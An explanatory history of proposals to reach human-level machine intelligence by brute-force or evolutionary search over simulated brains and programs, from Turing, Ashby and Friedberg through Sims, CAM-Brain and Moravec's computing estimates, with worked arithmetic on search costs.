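# Brute-force simulation of brains as a route to machine intelligence before a theory of intelligence

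## What the proposal says, and why blind search alone cannot work

Brute-force simulation of brains is a proposed way to build a machine with human-level intelligence before anyone can explain how intelligence works. Someone with enough computing power would generate a very large number of simulated brains, run each one, test it for intelligent behaviour and keep those that pass. In 1948 Alan Turing mentioned a search modelled on evolution, and versions of the idea have appeared ever since.

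The main reason to take the proposal seriously is that something like it has already worked once. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing intelligence is not extraordinarily hard for an evolutionary process. Engineers, the argument continues, will before long have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant amount of selection, using programs that vary and select candidate solutions, and so will get comparable results, including human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom presented this argument in order to examine it, and they had doubts about several of the steps. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described a more modern version, an "AI-generating algorithm" that would itself come up with network designs, learning rules and training environments. Clune contrasted this with the "manual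 AI approach" and argued that either could reach general AI first.

### The four parts of the procedure

Every version of the proposal needs a space of candidates, a simulator, a test, and a rule for choosing the next candidate. Nobody can set up the space, the simulator or the test without some prior knowledge.

A candidate is one simulated brain or program that the procedure generates, runs and tests. The space is everything the generator could produce, such as all wiring diagrams for a given number of neurons, or all strings of bits of a given length, read as programs. Whoever defines the space assumes that it contains something intelligent. For brains this assumption looks fairly good, since some arrangement of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) does produce intelligence, but a simplified neuron might leave out something that matters.

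To turn a candidate's description into behaviour, the simulator needs rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOPS measures how many such operations a computer performs per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that running a very simple model neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley, while models that lump neurons together need roughly 100 to 1,000 times less per neuron than the very simple model. The requirement therefore ranges from roughly 1 FLOPS per neuron to roughly 10 billion, depending on how much detail intelligence turns out to need.

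The test, or fitness function, scores each candidate and determines whether it is kept. Its designer must be able to recognise intelligence without being able to explain it, much as a tournament ranks chess players without explaining how they think. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that needs the most computation. A newborn's brain shows little of what it will be able to do at twenty, and they note that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate brain development and learning as well as thought.

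A rule that picks the next candidate at random needs no knowledge. A better rule needs some idea of which candidates resemble each other. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that a way to tell better trials from worse ones is, by itself, no improvement over trying everything. The searcher also needs what he called a "heuristic connection", some structure on the space that links untried candidates to the ones that did well.

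### Which theory the proposal does without

The procedure therefore relies on a lot of knowledge, including a theory of how the parts, neurons and synapses, work. "Without a theory" means only that the proposal does without a theory of intelligence, an account of how intelligent behaviour comes about that is good enough to design from.

The 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, distinguishes most carefully between copying a brain and understanding its intelligence. Its central hypothesis is that copying a particular brain requires a database of low-level facts about that brain and the local rules by which its state changes. People could in principle have all of that without understanding why the whole brain is intelligent. Robin Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares this to moving software to a new machine,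 which programmers can do without understanding the program if they understand the language it was written in.

The roadmap also concedes that some higher-level understanding is necessary, because without it nobody would know which data to collect or how to check the result. A search needs such understanding too, because it has to test whether each candidate is intelligent. But a search can probably use a cruder theory of the parts than a copy can, because it doesn't have to reproduce a particular brain. Any set of parts will do if some arrangement of them is intelligent.

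### What a search costs

The expected cost of a search is a product:

$$\text{expected cost} = (\text{expected number of candidates tried}) \times (\text{cost of running and testing one})$$

Blind search, the literal sense of "brute force", means trying candidates without using earlier results to choose the next one. If a share $p$ of the candidates would pass, drawing at random takes an average of $1/p$ trials to find one. Keeping a list to avoid repeats helps little, since it reduces that average by at most half. For $N$ candidates of which $m$ pass, the expected number of trials without repeats is $(N+1)/(m+1)$, a general result that *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) takes from earlier work by Igel and Toussaint.

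Made-up numbers can illustrate the two factors. A brain with $10^{11}$ simple neurons at 1,000 FLOPS each needs $10^{14}$ FLOPS to run in real time. Twenty simulated years last about $6 \times 10^{8}$ seconds, so raising and testing one candidate takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If one candidate in a million passed, the whole search would require about $6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Switching to the most detailed neurons would add seven orders of magnitude. But $p$ could be so far below one in a million that it would add many more.

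### Bremermann's limit and a string of 309 bits

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Hans Bremermann (1962), a mathematician at Berkeley, used physics to derive a limit on how much information any computer can process. By Einstein's equation, a computer of mass $m$ has at most $mc^2$ of energy to represent information. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement of limited duration can distinguish energies only to a limited precision. Dividing the available energy by Planck's constant $h$ gives a ceiling of $mc^2/h$ bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up to $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per second per gram. A computer with the mass of the Earth ($6 \times 10^{27}$ grams), running for the age of the Earth (at most $10^{10}$ years, or $3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds), could then process no more than about $10^{93}$ bits.

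Suppose that exactly one of the $2^{309}$ (about $10^{93}$) strings of 309 bits passes the test. Even if each trial used only one bit of processing, far less than a real trial would need, the planet-sized computer would need its whole history to get through the list. On average, it would find the passing string halfway through. Bremermann's own example had 300 variables, which at one bit per trial falls under the limit by a factor of several hundred; 309 is the shortest length that exceeds it.

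A string of 309 bits is about 39 characters of plain text. Bremermann estimated that human genes contain up to $10^{10}$ bits of information. Faster machines make almost no difference because every added bit doubles the number of possible strings, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search strings only ten bits longer.

Bremermann offered the limit as a conjecture. A later blog post, *Transcomputational Problems*, objects that his calculation assumes classical rather than quantum computing. Its better objection is that people rarely have to search blindly. For example, trying every possible divisor is an impractical way to check whether a large number is prime, but much faster methods work.

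Suppose the strings and the single winner stay the same, but the test now returns a score that goes up whenever one bit changes to its correct value. A search can start with any string, score it, and flip the first bit, keeping the flip if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. It then does the same for each remaining bit. This takes at most 310 trials, one for the starting string and one for each bit. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives this bound of $n+1$ trials for a standard scoring function on strings of $n$ bits. The procedure is called guided search because the scores of earlier candidates guide the choice of later ones, and here it reduces the number of trials from about $10^{93}$ to at most 310.

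The saving comes from the information in the score. As Doerr explains, a trial with $k$ possible outcomes can supply at most $\log_2 k$ bits about where the winner lies. A score that counts the correct bits in a 309-bit string has 310 possible values, so a trial can supply up to about 8 bits, and any method needs at least about 37 trials. A failure on a pass-or-fail test rules out only one string and leaves the rest equally likely. For that kind of problem, known as a needle in a haystack, provably no method can average fewer than $(N+1)/2$ trials. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill-climbing or evolutionary algorithm can find the needle in less than exponential time. A simulated evolution that used only a pass-or-fail test for human-level intelligence would therefore do no better than blind search.

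### Between the needle and the smooth slope

Real search spaces lie between these extremes. Bremermann described "points of stagnation", where no single change brings an improvement although a better candidate exists. In the smallest example, which has two bits, the string 00 scores one half, 01 and 10 score zero, and 11 scores one. A searcher at 00 who changes one bit at a time never leaves. Changing several bits at once quickly increases the number of combinations to try. A 309-bit string has about 48,000 pairs of bits, but around $2 \times 10^{18}$ sets of ten. Minsky thought that for hard problems the more usual trouble was flatness. Most small changes to a candidate do nothing and a few change everything, so the searcher wanders without learning anything. Minsky warned that hill-climbing "may do more harm than good" in such spaces.

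Measurement can partly settle which of these pictures fits artificial neural networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights (the network's adjustable numbers) would almost exactly reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. They got about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Other networks would be just as good, so the $p$ that matters for a search is larger, and nobody knows by how much. Even so, this estimate is far smaller than the $p$ of about one in $10^{93}$ in Bremermann's impossible search, and ordinary training still routinely finds such networks.

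Blind search can also succeed if it starts from a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a language model that had already been trained to predict text. They added small random changes to each copy's weights, scored every copy on a task such as arithmetic puzzles, and let the best 50 vote on the answers. No change depended on an earlier score. With equal training computation, the method mostly matched or beat standard ways of refining a model, which take hundreds of successive steps, though part of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. A larger share of the random changes helped in larger models. Near untrained weights, good solutions were too rare for random guessing to find.

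A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), shows that this guessing succeeds more often when the region of good weights is wider. Across 72 pairings of a model with a behaviour, random guesses found an improved copy in 17% of the cases where the region was widest and in none where it was narrowest. Blind search worked where an enormous guided search had already brought the weights close to many good candidates. The same guesses made from scratch would have failed, even on a faster computer.

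Structure therefore matters more than speed, and almost everyone who defends "brute force" in this debate means guided search with a great deal of computation, not blind search. Evolution was not a blind search either. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived, which he used to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Even $10^{40}$ blind trials would be enough to try every string of only about 132 bits. The evolutionary argument depends on a path of small improvements leading from simple nervous systems to brains like ours. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a world in which workable designs are so rare and isolated that evolution succeeds on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. More computing power would make the proposal workable if such a path exists, but would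 not help in the world they describe.

### Searching, copying, training

The three ways to build an intelligent system without a theory of intelligence are search, copying and training, and people often confuse them. Search varies candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones, so selection produces the design. Copying means measuring an existing brain and building an emulation, a model that reproduces that brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Evolution has already produced the design, so the hard parts are measuring the brain and having a good theory of its parts. Training usually adjusts a single network by gradient descent, which computes how each weight affects the error and changes all the weights a little to reduce it. This is an unusually well-informed form of guided search, because each step uses a direction for every weight, while an evolutionary algorithm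 has only a score for each candidate.

All three raise the question of which will come first, a working system or a theory that explains why it works. In an essay published by Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec cites the rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis" from Valentino Braitenberg, who both analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones. It means that composing a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than working out how an existing circuit does it. If that holds for whole minds, the working system should come first. Bremermann expected something closer to the opposite. Having shown that sheer quantity of computation would not be enough, he called for ingenuity applied to specific problems, and thought that searchers would need a theory of heuristics, the methods for discarding unpromising candidates without trying them.

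## 1948 to 2001: first attempts to find machine minds by variation and selection

In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Alan Turing distinguished three kinds of search: intellectual, genetical and cultural. In an intellectual search, a machine might try one program after another until it finds one that proves a given theorem. A "genetical or evolutionary search" is a search for a combination of genes, judged by its survival value. Turing thought the success of evolution gave some support to the idea that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search".

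That remark was about nature, and the report contains no plan for breeding machines. It describes "unorganised machines", networks of identical simple units wired at random. At each tick of a shared clock, every unit reads two others and outputs 0 if both were at 1, and 1 otherwise. In one version, a teacher outside the network could switch individual connections. Turing thought of a newborn's cortex as a network of this sort, which training gradually organises. He may have been the first person to suggest computing with random networks of neuron-like parts. His design contained a technical mistake, and researchers who later built such networks added components to get round it. The report was not published until the late 1960s, after his death, so the early experimenters are unlikely to have learned from it.

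### The child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Turing guessed that the program would need no more than $10^9$ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". With no days off, they would write $60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1000$, or about $1.1 \times 10^9$, digits.

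Turing wanted something quicker, and suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. Since nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

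He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, and after tracing the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

But tracing a weakness to its cause requires some understanding of how the candidate works, and Turing also wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. The two passages are consistent if the experimenters understand the machine at first but less and less as it learns. Turing expected their ignorance to be greatest in the later education of a machine that had started from a well-tried design. Earlier in the paper he had stated the capability-first position plainly, saying that he wanted to allow for machines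 that work even though their engineers, having used a largely experimental method, can't satisfactorily describe how.

Turing also saw that a score conveys little information. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel for giving instructions in some language. He had already taught a simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a real success.

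Turing favored trying candidates at random rather than in order when a problem has many solutions, because an orderly search may have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions before it reaches the first one. Teaching a machine seemed to him to be a problem of that kind. He illustrated the two methods with the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example doesn't quite fit his argument, because only 81 qualifies. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random draws with repeats would take about 150 tries on average.

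### Ashby's selection amplifier

An old objection to Turing's plan is that a machine can select only what its designer has made it select, and so can never outdo its designer. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), a founder of cybernetics, compared this in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* to the medieval engineer's belief that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. But a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, because his small effort releases a much larger supply of energy. Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way.

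Ashby's argument starts from the claim that intelligence is selection. Producing possible answers is easy. In a suitable code, the equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ is a string of 73 binary digits, and he calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this string more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child could write the equation too, but would write false ones just as readily, because the child has not yet learned to leave them out.

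A small selection can set off a larger one. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them makes a selection of one bit. The secretary who looks up the number has to pick it out of a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Likewise, a designer who doesn't know the solution to a problem could specify the conditions it has to meet, and build a machine that rejects one arrangement after another until it finds one that meets them.

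Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat, made of four interconnected boxes with a needle on each. If the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine kept changing its own internal settings until they settled there, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that came from a table of random numbers. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would make the needles stable. The Homeostat performed a blind search with a pass-or-fail test, and it could succeed only because enough of the settings passed.

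Ashby knew that this would not scale up by itself. For a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, testing every combination at one a second would take about $10^{1993}$ years. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would reduce this to about $10^{1981}$ years, which he called practically no change at all. If a searcher could instead settle each component separately, 100,000 tests would be enough, taking a little over a day at one a second.

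Ashby gave reasons to think that real problems are often nearer the easy end. Physical and social systems tend to divide, at least for a while, into parts that don't affect each other much. Small causes also tend to have small effects, so a searcher can learn about many candidates by sampling a few. Ashby thought evolution would have been far slower without this continuity. He considered chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. These points seem right, but the enormous saving in his example requires a searcher who can tell where the components are and test each one on its own, and he said less about how anyone would learn where they are.

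### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 Richard Friedberg, working at IBM, published an attempt to make a machine write its own programs. The programs were 64 instructions long and ran on a very simple simulated computer. A generator produced a random program, and the machine ran it on a tiny task and recorded whether the result was correct. One such task was computing the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0). After a success, every instruction in the program became more likely to appear again in the same position, whether or not it had contributed to the result.

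The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but Minsky reported in his 1961 survey that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper about ways to shorten the process, put the number of errors before the first successful trial at several hundred thousand. It estimated that a task combining two of this difficulty would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time.

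That estimate comes from multiplying probabilities. If one program in 300,000 does the first task, the same share does the second, and the two are independent, then only one program in 90 billion does both. Someone who could solve the tasks one after the other and join the results would need about 600,000 trials. Ashby used the same arithmetic with a thousand components instead of two.

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the results by changing how the machine generated and scored programs. Versions with the scoring mechanism did better than versions without it, and the researchers concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky rejected this conclusion. Even after all the changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine still did slightly worse than chance. He thought each improvement had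 worked only by making the search take larger steps, which made the search, and therefore its results, more like random drawing.

The disagreement is about which baseline to use. If the machine does better with its scores than without them, that is some evidence that the scores carried information. But guidance is meant to find a solution sooner than blind search would, so Minsky was right to ask for at least one result better than chance.

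He blamed the failure partly on the flatness described earlier, which he named the "mesa phenomenon". Changing one instruction in a program that doesn't work nearly always gives another program that doesn't work. Friedberg's machine changed one instruction at a time, so it learned almost nothing from most of its steps.

Minsky thought the deeper problem was how the machine assigned credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. Rewarding instructions separately makes sense only if each contributes more or less independently. The same difficulty arises in any long task. If winning a game of chess involves a million small decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit will hardly improve the next game.

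Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky considered the outstanding example of machine game-playing at the time, avoided this problem because it could learn from every move without waiting for the result of the game. At each move it compared its immediate estimate of the position with the estimate it reached by looking ahead, and used the difference to correct itself. It played about as well as an average person. The program still wasn't based on a theory of intelligence, but Samuel had supplied a good deal of knowledge about checkers, including the features of a position it used in its estimates.

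Friedberg and his colleagues had one clear success in the 1959 work, which came from dividing a problem into parts and dealing with them in order of difficulty. Minsky agreed that this helped, and pointed out that the experiment had not used the reinforcement mechanism. He came to believe that no learning system would handle very hard problems without first working through a graded sequence of easier ones. The only alternatives he could see were to give the machine advanced resources at the start, or to rely on "the fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".

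### Candidates that break less easily

In the experiments in their 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states and a table that gives an output and the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. These machines are harder to break than computer programs, which one wrong symbol can stop from running. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, traces this approach, known as evolutionary programming, to work by Fogel in 1964.

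Fogel believed that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's surroundings, so he had machines predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each machine in a small population was run on the symbols so far and scored on its predictions. Every machine then produced a mutated copy. A mutation could change one output or one transition, add or remove a state, or change the starting state. The better half of the enlarged population survived. After some rounds, the best machine predicted a symbol that none of them had seen. The real symbol was then added to the record, and the process continued.

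Changing one entry in the table affects only the predictions that use that entry, and each correct prediction adds to the score. Small changes therefore often produce small differences in score, which was not true of Friedberg's programs. The method worked well on simple repeating sequences.

Fogel, Owens and Walsh also evolved machines to predict a sequence with a 1 at the position of every prime number and a 0 everywhere else. Evolution drifted towards a machine with a single state that always predicted 0. This machine scored well because 832 of the first thousand whole numbers are not prime, but it identified no primes. Fogel, Owens and Walsh then changed the scoring to give more weight to the rare primes, and got machines that treated multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime. The simulator and the candidates stayed the same. The experimenters had to look at what the machines were doing to notice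 that their test was rewarding the wrong thing.

John Koza's genetic programming, which Altenberg dates to 1990, returned to Friedberg's aim of evolving programs. Koza represented each program as a parse tree, in which an operation such as addition has branches for its inputs, and those may have branches of their own. Swapping branches between two trees moves whole groups of instructions that already work together, and the resulting programs still run. Minsky had said that hill-climbing might become feasible in a flat space if someone found a different way to connect similar candidates, and Koza's trees were an attempt to find one.

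By then experimenters also had parallel computers. *The Genesys System* describes an experiment on a Connection Machine with some 16,000 processors and a typical population of about 65,000 simulated animals. The system could use either finite-state machines or small neural networks as the animals' controllers. Each animal had to follow a trail with turns, gaps and jumps, which got harder as it went on. The first generation was random and had no built-in ability to follow trails, but after 100 to 200 generations a large fraction of the population was nearly perfect.

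The size of the search space doesn't by itself show how much guided search achieved. Genesys tested only 13 million candidates, in 200 generations of 65,000 animals. Each candidate was a finite-state machine with 32 states, which takes 453 bits to write down, and Bremermann's planet-sized computer could not get through all the strings of even 309 bits. But many different machines can follow the same trail, so a blind search would also have needed to test far fewer than all of them.

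In 1998, forty years after Friedberg, William Langdon and Riccardo Poli compared search methods on a similar trail, using Koza-style programs instead of finite-state machines. They found that the published results of genetic programming, hill-climbing and a related method were not much better than random search. The space of programs was rugged, with plateaus separated by deep valleys. Their finding doesn't carry over directly to Genesys, which used other candidates and another trail. But it does mean that improvement over many generations isn't enough to show that selection beats chance by much, so experimenters still had to run the comparison with random search that Minsky had insisted on.

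### Sims's creatures

Karl Sims, at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved bodies together with the circuits that controlled them. In 1994 he published two papers on creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. Each creature's genetic description was a graph whose nodes stood for body parts. Each node contained another graph describing the local circuits, which read sensors and drove the joints. One part of the description could produce several copies of a limb, so a single mutation could change them all.

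The simulator let each creature move and scored it on a measure such as the distance it swam. About the best fifth survived and produced offspring, either by mutation or by combining two parents. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures each took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors. Such runs produced creatures that paddled, wriggled like snakes, walked, hopped or followed a light. In a second set of experiments, pairs of creatures competed for possession of a cube, so each one's score depended on its opponent.

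Sims also had to close loopholes in his test. A tall creature on land could reach a high speed just by falling over, so he let the creatures collapse and settle before measuring their speed. He warned that creatures would evolve ways of moving that exploited errors in the simulated physics.

Evolved systems are often hard to understand in detail. Sims argued that this was an advantage, because evolution can go beyond what people understand well enough to design. He suggested that evolving intelligent creatures might be easier than designing them.

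The creatures seem to support his view, at least for behaviour as simple as theirs, since nobody had to work out how a four-block animal should swim. But the work did not produce cleverer animals as computers improved. Nick Cheney and colleagues observed in 2016 that evolved virtual creatures had hardly become more complex in over twenty years. They attributed this to the way bodies and controllers depend on each other. Once a controller has adapted to a body, almost any change to the body makes the creature clumsier, and selection removes the creature before its controller can adapt again. Bodies therefore stop changing early in the run, and from then on evolution only tunes controllers for a body that may not be very good.

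### CAM-Brain

In 1993, Hugo de Garis began a project at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. The neurons would grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update their state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. A genetic description steered the growth of branching connections through the grid. The project was called CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machines (CAMs) that were to run the grid.

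De Garis planned to build the brain from small modules, each evolved separately for its own function. People he called brain architects would connect them. He held that nobody needed to understand how a module worked as long as it scored well.

Michael Korkin's Colorado company, Genobyte, eventually built dedicated hardware for the project, called the CAM-Brain Machine. It used 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring the user can change. According to de Garis and Korkin, it could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in seconds, and update a brain of 75 million neurons fast enough to control a planned robot kitten in real time. Seventy-five million neurons was less than a tenth of the original target, but far more than anyone else was proposing to evolve.

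De Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in June 2001. The project left behind the hardware and a number of small evolved modules for jobs such as making an output signal follow a given curve. Nobody assembled the modules into a working brain of anything like the planned size, so the kitten never got one.

Lack of money ended the project, but rough arithmetic suggests that more funding would only have postponed another problem. The kitten's brain of 75 million neurons needed around 65,000 modules. At ten seconds each, the machine could have evolved them all in about a week. But each module also needed a test, and somebody had to decide what it should do and how it should connect to the others. If that took one person one day per module, the kitten's brain would have taken almost 180 years of work, and the billion-neuron brain, with its million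 modules, about 2,700 years. The second figure is close to the 3,000 years of work in Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years.

One day per module is a guess, and people could have reused many designs, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figure. To write a test for every module, the architects would have needed to know which functions make up a kitten's mind and how they fit together, which is a large part of a theory of intelligence. Evolving the modules separately made the search feasible for the reason Ashby gave, but only by leaving the hardest part of the problem to the designers.

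### What faster computers would have changed

More computing power would have rescued some of these efforts, at least for a while. Friedberg's doubled task, for example, was estimated to need a million computer hours. A large machine of the late 1950s, such as the IBM 704, carried out about 40,000 instructions a second, so a million hours is roughly $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ instructions. One core of an ordinary modern processor executes that many within a day. But combining three such tasks would multiply the time by several hundred thousand again, to centuries on the same core, and adding a fourth would increase it to tens of millions of years.

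On the doubled task, Friedberg would have gained more from replacing his learning mechanism with random drawing than from using a modern processor core, which is about 100,000 times as fast as an IBM 704. If the machine really was 1,000 times slower than chance on tasks like these, random drawing would have needed a few hundred trials for a single task instead of a few hundred thousand. For the doubled task the speedup is squared, to a factor of a million, which would have cut the million hours to about one hour on the computers of 1959.

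The rugged spaces increased the number of trials in the formula given earlier, and faster hardware does not reduce that number. The scores of the trail followers and the swimmers rose gradually, so a larger population or a longer run could be expected to improve results, up to a point. The single-state prime predictor was a different kind of failure, because a faster computer would only have found it sooner.

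None of these experiments was large enough to test the evolutionary argument at full scale. Genesys tried about 13 million candidates in a long run, and Sims at most 30,000, while the low end of Baum's estimate for the number of creatures that have ever lived is $10^{30}$. Most of the candidates also lived only for moments, in worlds that contained only a trail or a patch of ground. The experiments' failure to produce anything like general intelligence is therefore weak evidence about what a search as large as evolution's would produce. Hans Moravec and others later tried to estimate how much computation such a search would take.

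## 1976 to 2014: estimating the computing needed to repeat evolution

Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford in the early 1970s when he decided that AI researchers were short of computing power rather than ideas. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that their machines were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought engineers could succeed with enough power mainly because evolution had already produced intelligence without any understanding of it.

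Moravec thought evolution and engineering were versions of the same process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best, and combine successes from different lines. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of parts, but both can cope by designing small subassemblies first and then combining them. He believed evolution had worked this way, from amino acids through proteins, cells and organs to whole animals. He concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

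Working in stages brings the saving that Ashby had described, under the same condition that each stage has a test. In evolution, the test is whether each intermediate animal survives, but an engineer has to invent a test for each stage.

Moravec also argued that intelligence had evolved more than once. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours when both had only a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses have large brains and learn quickly. He described a film in which an octopus tries several times to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, fails, and then pulls out the cork. Crows, whose last common ancestor with us was an early reptile, use other parts of the brain for what mammals do with the cortex.

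Moravec expected AI to develop the way flight had. Birds had shown that heavy things can fly, but people couldn't do it until they had engines with enough power for their weight. They worked out the finer points of aerodynamics most effectively after they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. Moravec claimed that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

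His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this last claim "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), written about an earlier draft. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for.

McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures against him. They implied that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, and that the standard AI computer of the time took 160 seconds per operation. That computer could therefore fully analyse one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force method existed, he should have been able to show it working slowly on one picture.

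This reply seems decisive against the claim that people already had the methods. It is weaker against the claim that more power would help them find the methods, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can try fewer than 200 programs a year. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase in power.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had learned to imitate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he described it as making a million detections of edges or movement about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 computer instructions for each similar detection, so matching the retina would take

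$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

The scaling is the doubtful part, because nobody knew whether a cubic centimetre of cortex does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his estimate had risen from $10^{12}$ in the early 1970s, when he counted switching operations, to $10^{13}$ in the 1980s, when he scaled up the retina by number of neurons. It rose to $10^{14}$ when he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 article puts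 the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by those numbers would give $10^{12}$ again, so choosing between neuron count and volume, both reasonable methods, changes the estimate by a factor of 100.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But a third or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible, so the match is weak evidence for his estimate.

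An estimate of $10^{14}$ instructions per second for 100 billion neurons works out to 1,000 per neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating the computing needed to run efficient programs that do the job of whole groups of neurons, and somebody would have to find those programs.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, his essay for Edge, he argued that simulating a brain neuron by neuron takes more computing but makes the search easier, because nobody has to discover a cleverer way to do what each group of neurons does. With good neuron models and a wiring diagram, the work would be straightforward though enormous. A more abstract program might run on existing computers, but finding it might take geniuses lifetimes or be beyond human ability. In the formula given earlier, reducing the computing needed to run each candidate can therefore increase the number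 of candidates that someone has to try.

Moravec expected the robot industry to do the searching. He had written in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) that AI is "very like evolution", and that researchers should try different approaches and see which ones work. In the Edge essay he predicted that companies would fill increasingly powerful computers with slightly better robot minds, and customers would decide which ones survived. No great intellectual leaps would be necessary, he argued, because "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". The power of personal computers was doubling every year, while the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years.

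He did not estimate how many trials that would take. An industry that tested a million designs a year for a century would make $10^8$ trials, whereas Baum estimated that evolution had tested at least $10^{30}$ creatures. Moravec said that human foresight allows bigger and quicker steps than blind evolution, but on these numbers foresight would have to make up nearly all of the difference, and trial and error could fill the gaps only if they were small.

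### Two arguments from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into its simplest form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

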